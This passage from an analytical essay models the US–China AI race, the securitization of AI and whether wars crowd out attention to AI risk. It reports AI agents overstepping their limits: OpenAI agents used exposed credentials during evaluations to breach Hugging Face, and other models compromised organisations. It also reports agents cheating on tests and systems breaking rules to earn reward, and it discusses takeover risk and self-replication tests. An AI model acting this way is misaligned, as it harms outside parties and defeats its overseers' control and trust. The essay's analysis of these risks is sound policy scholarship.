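When p is 20%, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. When p is 50%, they face a coordination game, in which each does best by doing the same as the other. The greater danger makes mutual restraint stable, but mutual racing remains stable too. Katzke and Futerman similarly call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, because two states that fear losing control would both rather hold back, provided each trusts the other to do so.

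A second racer would probably add to the danger, because either project could fail. If each project carried an independent 50% risk, racing would still be better for a state whose rival was racing, since it would be worth 0.14 and holding back would be worth 0.05. The risk per project would have to exceed about 82% before a state preferred to hold back alone.

A state does need less trust in its rival to hold back when the danger is greater. With a single shared risk, a state that puts p at 50% should hold back only if it is at least 69% sure that its rival will too. If it puts p at 80%, it needs to be only 18% sure.

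Hostility makes restraint harder. If the two states were on better terms and losing was worth 0.5, the confidence needed at a p of 50% would fall from 69% to 56%. Friendlier states would probably also trust each other more. They could fear the same AI and would find it easier to hold back, so restraint that comes from this fear is not a benefit of conflict. Conflict contributes to restraint only if it makes leaders take the danger more seriously. The Cuban missile crisis did this for nuclear war, and arms control agreements followed.

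### RAND's version of the game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use slightly different assumptions and reach the same result. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their game one of two countries is certain to build it, and each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. Getting AGI first is worth A and getting it second is worth B. A country at the normal pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. Accelerating is then the better choice, whatever the rival does, if

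(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If c is larger than the left-hand side, the countries are in a coordination game, where restraint is possible but each country still wants to accelerate if it believes the other will. With A at 1, B at 0.1 and x at 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.27, so the expected harm c must exceed 0.27. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND modeling paper, also finds that shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

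Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which the money countries earn from AI before AGI arrives gives them another reason to race. Suppose c is 0.1 larger than the advantage from accelerating, so fear alone would make restraint stable. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country still gains by abandoning restraint if doing so earns it just over 0.011 more per round. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn over 0.1 more. Ordinary profits can therefore outweigh a common danger while AGI seems far off, but they matter less as it gets closer.

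### When fear is enough

A shared danger restrains two rival governments only if both believe it is serious. If one puts the risk at 50% and the other at 20%, the second will race whatever the first does. The first will expect this and race too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the risks identically, which makes agreement look easier than it is.

Restraint is also less likely if either side blames the other for the danger. A government that blames its rival will expect it to cheat and will value an agreement less. If mutual restraint were worth 0.4, racing against a restrained rival would be the better choice until p reached 60%.

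For a shared danger to restrain rivals, each side must also need the other's restraint. A government that thinks its engineers can build safe AI will consider its own project nearly risk-free and see little reason to wait. Fear of a careless rival may make it more eager to finish first.

Finally, each side must be able to check what the other is doing. In the example with p at 50%, inspections that raised a government's confidence in its rival from 50% to 80% would turn restraint from a bad choice into a good one, even if nothing else changed.

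### The Baruch Plan, smallpox and COVID-19

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to control atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and would not give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

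The American and Soviet governments both knew what atomic bombs could do. But Moscow had more reason to fear the American monopoly than atomic weapons in general, and the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy would have let that monopoly continue during the transition. The United States had little immediate need for Soviet restraint, because nobody else had a bomb. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan. The shared danger of misaligned AI could likewise fail to produce an agreement if Beijing feared an American lead more.

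Cooperation against smallpox went much better. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate the disease. The Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of vaccine, and an American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign that began in 1967. The last natural case occurred in 1977. Neither superpower blamed the other for smallpox or had to give up any military strength to fight it, and health workers could see for themselves whether people were still catching it.

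Yet during the same period the Soviet Union was secretly preparing smallpox for use as a weapon. It continued after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which did not provide for inspections. Abraham and colleagues cite the convention as a case where a shared danger led adversaries to restrain themselves. Given the Soviet programme, the convention is better evidence for their other claim, that such agreements need verification.

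So the same two rivals cooperated against the disease but failed to restrain themselves over the weapon. Rivals in AI could likewise share safety research but fail to agree to slow down. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so every state has a reason to share solutions to the alignment problem. Sharing a solution is like donating vaccine, since it helps even if the recipient can't be trusted. Agreeing to slow down is more like giving up a weapon, because it requires trusting the rival to do the same.

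Relations between the United States and China got worse during the COVID-19 pandemic, even though neither country could doubt the danger for long. President Trump called COVID-19 the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought it to Wuhan. China also restricted what outside investigators could see. Each country could protect itself to some extent by closing its borders and making its own vaccines.

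Scientists cooperated better. In January 2020 a team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai published the genome of the COVID-19 virus, and vaccine makers around the world used the sequence. Chinese authorities ordered his laboratory to close the day after it was published.

| | Baruch Plan | Smallpox eradication | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did both believe in the danger? | Yes, but Moscow also feared the US monopoly | Yes | Yes, after the first weeks |
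| Did they avoid blaming each other? | No | Yes | No |
| Did each need the other? | The US did not yet | Yes, to end the disease everywhere | Partly |
| Could they check? | Only through controls that Moscow rejected | Yes | Poorly |
| Result | Arms race | Eradication | Worse relations |

Both failed cases fell short on several conditions, so we can't tell from them which condition mattered most. But COVID-19 shows that a deadly and obvious common danger isn't enough to restrain rivals.

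### The attack on Hugging Face

The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 gave governments a real AI incident to react to. According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents trying to solve evaluation tasks found exposed login details and used them to get into outside services. They attacked one other service and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

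Hugging Face noticed the attack using AI that looks for unusual activity. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company then had AI agents reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, warned Hugging Face the next day and publicly took responsibility on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

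OpenAI promised to support a joint investigation, and *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) gives the company's first account of the incident. Other AI executives soon pressed OpenAI for more details, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its technical report in late August, and the independent evaluator METR published its own investigation. The most detailed public accounts therefore came from the two companies and a non-profit rather than from any government.

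For five days after Hugging Face's announcement, the public knew that an AI had attacked the company but not who had built it. The uncertainty did little harm, because both companies were American and on good terms. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would probably have suspected American spies, and "our models did it by themselves" would have sounded like an excuse.

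Similar incidents happened in both countries, which makes it harder for either to put all the blame on the other. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that Anthropic's models compromised three organisations in the same month. Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of their safety tests.

Governments treated AI both as a shared danger and as a reason to compete. Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). At the meeting, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for talks about AI. The Trump administration had also introduced nominally voluntary reviews of new models before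 release. But Trump spoke of AI as a contest to win. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which made strong joint action very difficult.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the attack itself. Between the attack and the summit, the Anthropic researcher resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown, though Amodei gave the attack as one of his reasons. The attack may have influenced governments mainly by changing what AI companies were willing to say in public.

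The conditions for mutual restraint are still mostly missing. Trump and China's Foreign Ministry both dismissed the companies' warnings in September, so neither government clearly puts p high enough to make restraint worthwhile. The two governments also have no agreed way to check each other's AI projects. The shared danger has led them to talk, and it has had some effect on American companies. ABC News reports that Anthropic announced a slowdown in September and that OpenAI scaled back its AI development. But both companies kept releasing new models, and neither government backed a slowdown, so the shared danger should lower estimates of b and d only slightly for now. A worse incident would probably persuade more people that the danger is real, but if one country's AI did the damage in the other, the damaged country could also blame its rival.

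## What happens to misalignment when AI becomes a security issue

The attack on Hugging Face and the rivalry with China give governments a reason to treat AI as a security issue. That could reduce the risk from misalignment, because governments spend more and act faster when they think survival is at stake. It could also increase the risk, because security officials mostly deal with human enemies rather than misaligned AI.

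### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, usually someone with authority, claims that a threat could destroy something valuable (the "referent object") and asks an audience to accept exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency spending. If the audience agrees, the securitization succeeds. The book describes securitization as a move that "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game" (quoted in E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse*).

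For example, a president might tell Congress that China will soon use AI to overpower the United States, and ask it to let the armed forces skip the usual tests. The president is the speaker, the United States is the referent object, Congress is the audience, and skipping the tests is the exceptional measure.

Securitisation theory explains how people come to treat something as a threat to survival, whether or not it is one. According to E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, the referent object (the thing seen as threatened) can be an identity or an endangered species, but in military matters it is still the state.

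### Why humanity usually loses to the nation

Macrosecuritization, as used here, means treating an issue as a security threat to all of humanity. Reagan's remark about aliens was a small example. According to the tribute *Nathan Sears*, the political scientist asked why the great powers had agreed to take extraordinary action against some threats to humanity, such as biological weapons and nuclear proliferation, but not others. His answer, according to *Against Aschenbrenner*, was that appeals to protect the nation had prevailed over appeals to protect humanity. In *Existential security* (2020), Sears had also warned that a national security approach could make such threats worse.

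An audience that accepts a claim about the nation can act on it, because the nation already has a government, taxpayers and an army. Acting on a claim about humanity requires several governments to accept it at once. If three great powers each had an independent 60% chance of accepting it, there would be only a 22% chance that all three did.

Matthew Rendall, lead author of the article on the triple risk of an AI race, built on Sears's work in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). He summarises the argument in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people saw the danger, armies and alliances had come to depend on the bomb, and giving it up had become very difficult.

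Rendall also argues that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but risk a much worse disaster if deterrence fails. If the chance of that disaster is 1% a year, a leader in office for four years faces a risk of about 4%, while the risk over fifty years is about 40%. Each leader gets most of the benefit and leaves most of the risk to later generations.

AI could follow the same path. Rendall cites Yudkowsky and Soares, who compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money, but the top one kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. Rendall also doubts that the danger ends once someone aligns a superintelligence, since the alignment might not last.

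The part of his argument about later generations may fit AI less well. If Christiano is right that there is a high risk of takeover within three years, today's leaders would suffer the consequences themselves. But that would motivate them only if they believed it, and disagreement about the danger is as common now as it was in 1945. By the time the evidence convinces them, limits may be harder to agree on.

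In *Existential security*, a critical response to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether macrosecuritization would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Individual governments would still hold any emergency powers created in humanity's name, and they might use them against each other or their own citizens. Successful macrosecuritization could therefore lower the risk of AI takeover while raising the risk of human tyranny.

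### Why it matters what a government calls the threat

"AI is a national security issue" can mean that a rival state will have better AI, that criminals will misuse AI, or that the AI itself will escape control. These call for different measures:

| What the government calls the threat | Likely measures | Likely effect on takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state | Faster development, secrecy, chip controls, fewer limits on military use | b and d up; f either way |
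| Terrorists or criminals using AI | Tests for dangerous knowledge, screening of users, limits on access | f somewhat down |
| The AI system | Tests for hidden goals, limits on deployment, reports of incidents | b, d and f down |

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* examines 25 statements by government agencies, scientific and technical organisations, and the media. It finds two main ways of talking about AI. One emphasises specific adversaries and justifies extraordinary measures, while the other describes risks and favours preventing them through ordinary regulation.

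Fear of a foreign enemy can also make officials accept more danger from AI, as in the race models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

But security language doesn't have to lead to a race. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed deterrence by sabotage, treats loss of control as a national security problem alongside rival states and terrorism. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) compares AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. In the worst case, each could kill thousands of people in a short time. The paper proposes a system for dealing with AI incidents, which would help against misaligned AI even if officials adopted it mainly because they feared terrorists.

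Secrecy makes it easier for governments to securitize AI. Researchers who use a model every day know what it can and can't do, and *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that this makes them resist abstract claims about threats. Few people have such experience with a classified model, so few can object. A government that moves its best AI into secret projects therefore has fewer people who could tell it that the threat from a rival is exaggerated, or that its own AI is less reliable than it thinks.

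### Why officials tend to prefer a human enemy

McDonald (2024), in *Emergency measures*, compares how Western states treated terrorism and climate change in the early twenty-first century. Climate change was clearly the greater threat to life, but terrorism was more prominent on the security agenda. *Progressive and Regressive Securitisation* calls securitization regressive when it is built on a threatening "Other", and finds this kind increasingly common.

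Some ordinary methods of analysis favour human enemies too. Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* uses a familiar formula from national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat here covers actors, their intentions and their capabilities. If an analyst gives a misaligned AI a threat score near zero because it has no hostile intention, the product is also near zero, however terrible the consequence. The formula can still work if the analyst thinks to count the AI as an actor and its unintended goals as intentions.

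In a survey of American national security professionals, 72% put misuse of AI by adversaries among the top three threats, more than chose any other threat (Institute for Security and Technology, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). But most also saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership (Institute for Security and Technology, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey. The last responses came in on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, so respondents might now rank the threats differently.

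### The renamed British and American institutes

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not focus on freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Someone who read only the announcement might have expected the institute to do less work on misalignment.

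The institute's later work suggests otherwise. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether an AI could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. Models could already do many of the steps but did not yet pose a credible threat of completing the whole process. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research, with contributions from governments, companies and charities. Rendall and colleagues also cite the institute's report on a security incident in July 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn reward.

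The American AI Safety Institute was much smaller, and Congress gave it about $10 million in 2024. Its director left in February 2025. At about the same time, the Trump administration tried to dismiss all federal employees still on probation, who according to Rendall and colleagues included most of those working on AI. In March, Wired reported that the institute had removed "AI safety" from the skills it expected of outside researchers who worked with it.

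In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He gave CAISI the job of testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and of comparing American AI with that of adversaries. In September it published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has also published examples of AI agents cheating on its tests, which is closer to misalignment than the rest of this work.

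| | Staff | Money | Published work after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Gained a criminal misuse team | A new fund of over £15 million for alignment research | Tests of AI copying itself; a 2026 incident report |
| US institute | Lost its director; dismissals across government hit AI staff | About $10 million in 2024, before the change | An evaluation of DeepSeek; examples of agents cheating |

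The British institute did more on misalignment than the American one, even though only the British institute has "security" in its new name. Security concerns also explain little of what the American institute lost. The dismissals were government-wide and came before the renaming, and Lutnick's complaint was about regulation. Under its old name, the institute had already worked largely on misuse and set up a national security task force in November 2024. Rivalry with China is easier to see in the American institute's choice of subjects, such as DeepSeek.

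We can't tell what the British institute would have done under its old name. The new name may have helped it keep the support of a government that cared more about growth and crime than about distant risks. Or its researchers may have just carried on with work they had already planned.

### The Security Council briefing of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, at a UN Security Council meeting called by France, AI company heads asked the Council to treat AI as a danger to everyone. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Altman said "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that no member could contain the threat alone.

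This was an attempt at macrosecuritization, with company heads and a scientist as speakers, humanity as the referent object and the Council's 15 members as the audience. But they asked for fairly modest measures, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what AI can do, and secure channels for warning each other about threats. Amodei wanted a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and ways for states to check each other's claims about their models.

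The government representatives were divided. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said the company heads were right and promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming cliques and against unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony". Russia's representative agreed that humans must control AI but wanted each state to decide how, according to Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), a Xinhua report in Chinese.

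Britain and France therefore largely accepted the claim, the United States rejected the remedy, and China used part of its speech to complain about its rivals. The same habit appeared at the Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China said AI must not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people.

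News reports of the 2026 meeting mention no resolution, staff or budget. The meeting has probably had very little effect on b, d and f so far. But it did present loss of control to ministers as a matter of international security, and it may make agreement easier after a worse incident. The speakers also had commercial interests in the result, which gave skeptical governments an excuse to ignore them.

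### What security status gives and takes away

Treating AI as a security issue can give safety researchers access, information and resources that are otherwise hard to get. A developer may show a government its unreleased models if officials can keep them secret. Intelligence agencies can tell testers what foreign developers are doing, which might correct an exaggerated fear of a rival. An agency with a security role also finds it easier to ask for money, computers and legal powers.

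Work on misalignment can grow even if its share of the budget shrinks. Suppose an institute has 100 staff, 20 of whom study misalignment, and it triples in size because AI becomes a security issue. If the share of staff studying misalignment falls from 20% to 10%, 30 people will study it, ten more than before. If the share falls to 5%, only 15 will.

Treating AI as a security issue also limits who can warn about misalignment. It shuts out testers without clearances and can make officials who raise doubts about a national project look disloyal. A warning that the country's own AI is misaligned is especially unwelcome if the government has said that everything depends on that AI. An agency organised to deal with spies and terrorists will also tend to hire people who know about those threats rather than misalignment.

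### What to look for in a new policy

The most useful way to tell whether a government is worried about misalignment or a rival is to check whether its limits on AI apply to its own systems. A government worried mainly about a rival has reason to restrict foreign systems and exempt its own armed forces. If it is worried about misalignment, it has to test its own systems as strictly as anyone else's, because its army's AI could also escape control. By this measure, Hegseth was treating a rival as the threat in his January 2026 memo, which listed testing among the "blockers" to eliminate.

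Several details usually reveal more than the title or the speech that introduces a policy:

- **Power to stop a model.** Can the testers delay a deployment, and can a commander or minister overrule them by saying that it is urgent?
- **What they test for.** Tests for help with weapons find misuse. Tests for deception, hidden goals and self-copying are aimed at misalignment.
- **People and money.** How many staff work on misalignment after the change, and does that work have its own budget?
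- **Publication.** Can the testers publish bad news about a domestic developer, or only about a foreign one?
- **What happens if the rival pulls ahead.** If the limits lapse at that point, they will be weakest when developers are most tempted to rush.

Many policies will provide mixed evidence. When the US government took Anthropic's most advanced models off the market in June 2026, it restrained a domestic company, but it was worried about people using the models for hacking. The same power could stop a misaligned model, but only if someone had looked for misalignment and officials believed the findings.

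## Whether wars and crises crowd out attention to AI risk

During a war, officials may not have time to consider and act on a finding that an AI model is misaligned, and voters may be too worried about the fighting to care. If so, fewer people would demand precautions and fewer officials would enforce them, which would raise d and f. A long war could also delay research and treaties, and so raise r.

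One possible cause is that people can worry about only so much at once. Elke Weber of Princeton University coined the term "finite pool of worry" for this idea, according to WSHU's *Study finds COVID-19 distracted people, forcing climate change to the back burner* (2022). Another possible cause is limited time. A president can attend only so many meetings, a legislature has only so many days for votes, and an evening news programme may last half an hour. Voters could stay just as worried about AI while Congress spends the week on a war. In that case, reminding the public of the danger would do little good.

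### Climate concern during COVID-19

The pandemic was a good test of the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis because it began suddenly and had little to do with older worries such as climate change. Political scientists at Stony Brook University studied tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021. As COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, the tweets became less negative and contained less fear and anger, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022).

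But tweets are a poor measure of worry, since people may tweet more about the virus without worrying less about other things. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020) measured worry and attention separately in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, using surveys, tweets and news reports from the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but worried about them as much as before.

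Other surveys are also evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. In Britain, 1,858 people answered questions about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and their concern hardly fell. Across 28 European countries, concern rose slightly between 2020 and 2021, and people who feared COVID-19 more tended to worry more about the climate too. One explanation is that a frightening event makes people more anxious in general.

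AI takeover is a newer worry than climate change, so a crisis might displace it more easily. In the closest experiment on AI, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. However, both worries are about AI, so reading about one may bring the other to mind, whereas a war over a shipping lane would remind few people of misaligned AI.

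### How busy news affects governments

There is stronger evidence that a shortage of time and news space changes what governments do. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examined about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 and found that the US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Games had no bearing on how much help victims needed, so they probably reduced relief by crowding disasters out of the news.

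A warning about a dangerous AI model could lose news coverage in the same way if it came out in the first week of a war. But governments decide on disaster relief within days, while an AI law takes months, so losing a week of coverage should matter less for an AI law.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 affected climate policy differently, because Europe was buying oil and gas from Russia. Germany brought coal plants back into use. But in May the European Commission proposed raising the EU's 2030 target for renewable energy from 40% to 45%, partly to end its dependence on Russian fuel. The war gave governments another reason to adopt a climate policy they already wanted. AI precautions may fare better in a war if they also help to win it. Protecting model weights from spies would more easily help a war effort than searching models for hidden goals.

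### Public concern during the Iran war

The 2026 Iran war is a messy natural experiment. For several weeks the war was a leading concern. Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026) reports that in late March 29% of American voters named Iran, foreign policy or war as the most important issue, more than named the economy. By its report of 27 April, after a ceasefire, the economy was the top issue again.

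The war could hardly have made AI less of a priority for the public, because it was barely one to begin with. Between March and September, Gallup's *Most Important Problem* found that 3% to 8% of Americans named war in the Middle East as the country's top problem, while no more than 1% named computers and technology.

People were still worried about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% by 30 March 2026, a month into the war. In Quinnipiac's September poll it was 53%, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

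Concern about AI stayed high seven months into the war, which counts against simple crowding out, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and the war uses up much of it. But the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' calls for a slowdown came during those months, and they might have alarmed people even more without the war.

Opinion on AI also swings widely for other reasons. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. That share had fallen to 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, and YouGov's *Americans are increasingly likely to say AI will negatively affect society* (2025) shows it rising again before the Iran war. The longer trend differs by political ideology, which a war that reduced everyone's concern would not explain. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly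 likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives.

### Official activity during the Iran war

Officials kept working on AI throughout the war, and their activity did not follow the fighting:

| Period in 2026 | The war | AI in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February to 7 April | Heavy fighting | A new presidential technology council focused on AI |
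| 8 April to 7 July | Ceasefire | Ten AI bills clear a House committee |
| Rest of July | Fighting resumes | New bills on frontier AI security |
| August and September | Another truce, with shipping still disrupted | More proposals after the summer's AI incidents |

Congress remained active on AI after fighting resumed in July, which suggests that the war was not crowding the subject out. Members introduced a bill on testing frontier models and an "AI Kill Switch Act" within three days of each other, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The bills came just after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. In September, LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, also linked the new proposals to concern that developers were losing control of their models. News desks also covered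 both subjects. In early December, CBS News ran live pages on the war and on Jensen Huang's Senate testimony about AI chips, as the menu of its article *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* shows.

However, introducing a bill takes much less of Congress's time than passing one. As of 21 July, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026). Duball blamed the lack of progress on the election calendar and long-standing disagreements, both of which would have existed without the war. A bill that had enough support to pass but lost its place to a war debate would be much better evidence of crowding out.

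People can worry about AI without making officials act on it, so high public concern doesn't show how much attention officials gave it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. But 1% or fewer call technology the country's top problem, so a politician who postpones AI safety until after a war risks few votes.

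### Money, staff and diplomats

A war can use up resources that governments need elsewhere. The United States paused a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan in May because the Iran war had strained its stocks of munitions, according to X-Risk Daily's *US pauses $14bn Taiwan arms sale amid Iran conflict* (2026), an automated news digest. AI safety competes with defence for public money rather than for munitions.

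Small programmes may escape budget cuts. In February 2025 Britain announced that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to pay for defence, but five months later the same government launched the Alignment Project, which was tiny by comparison. Cutting such a small programme would save almost nothing, though its size also means few ministers would fight to protect it.

Philanthropic funding depends on donors' wealth as well as their attention. Much of the money for AI safety has come from a few people who made their fortunes in technology and finance. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund stopped paying grants, including those for AI safety, even though concern about AI had not fallen. A war that crashed technology shares could reduce funding in a similar way. A war over Taiwan would be much more likely to do this than the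 Iran war, because it would directly harm chip companies.

Staff may be harder to replace than money. Few people can test a frontier model for hidden goals, and many of them also know how to find security flaws. In a war with frequent cyberattacks, a government might reassign them to defend power grids. That would weaken work on misalignment even if its budget stayed the same.

Diplomats face a similar problem, since the same senior officials often handle both crises and arms control. In August 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union were about to announce talks on limiting nuclear missiles when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. President Johnson called off the announcement, and outrage at the invasion, rather than a lack of time among diplomats, delayed the talks until November 1969. The Iran war did not keep AI off the agenda of the UN Security Council or of Trump's meeting with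 Xi in September 2026, though the United States and China were not fighting each other.

### When AI plays a visible part in the war

A war can also draw attention to AI if people see armies using it. In late March, a report carried by the news syndicator ArcaMax said the United States' use of AI in the Iran war was adding urgency to the American debate on AI. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the Pentagon was investigating whether AI had contributed to a targeting error. Fake AI-made pictures and videos of the war also spread on social media, according to Pew Research Center's *AI images blur reality of Iran war* (2026).

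This attention went mostly to what people were doing with AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a wartime meeting of House members where Representative Yassamin Ansari raised the use of AI against Iran. Representative John McGuire worried instead that an AI might stop the American military from using lethal force because it judged this immoral. Either concern could lead to new rules for military AI without anybody testing it for hidden goals. McGuire's could even lead the armed forces to demand models that never refuse an order.

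The public also worries more about misuse. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. A war in which an AI visibly disobeyed its own side would probably raise concern about misalignment much more than one in which an AI hit the wrong target.

### How to measure crowding out

AI coverage might drop during a war because little happened in AI that week, or because coverage was already falling. Both problems appear in the monthly counts of newspaper stories about climate change in *The fog of war emanating from the Trump administration* (Media and Climate Change Observatory, 2026). In February 2026, almost all of which came before the Iran war, coverage was already 31% lower than a year earlier. In March, the first full month of the war, it was 38% lower than a year earlier, so the March figure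 alone isn't evidence of severe crowding out.

If climate coverage had stayed 31% below the previous year, March would have had 69 stories for every 100 in March 2025. It had 62, about 10% fewer. For April, the Media and Climate Change Observatory found coverage down 33% from a year earlier, a shortfall of only about 3% against the same baseline. The war may have caused these shortfalls, but monthly counts normally vary by several percent. The largest monthly fall in March, 36%, was in Middle Eastern newspapers, which had the most reason to cover the war. Many of the remaining climate stories were about the war's effect on oil and gas, and such changes in subject can't be seen from the number of stories alone.

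A fairer test would compare the coverage and official response that similar AI incidents received on busy and quiet news days, as Eisensee and Strömberg did with disasters. Surveys should question the same people before and during a war. The best records of officials' attention would be hearings, votes, staff assignments and the number of days between a warning and a decision.

Even a short crisis can do harm if a serious warning about AI arrives during it. Suppose a crisis leads leaders to ignore AI for four weeks of a year, and that warnings that require a decision within days arrive at random. With two such warnings a year, there is about a 15% chance that at least one falls in those four weeks. With twelve a year, the chance is about 62%. Crowding out may therefore be a minor problem while AI develops slowly but a serious one during an intelligence explosion, when leaders might need to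 make an urgent decision every month.

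## Checking against the Cold War record on nuclear weapons safety

Before AI, nuclear weapons were the technology people most feared could end civilisation, and two bitter rivals built tens of thousands of them. Many of the American accident reports are now public. We can use them to check whether rivalry makes people careless with a dangerous technology, and how quickly anyone corrects mistakes.

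### The always/never requirement

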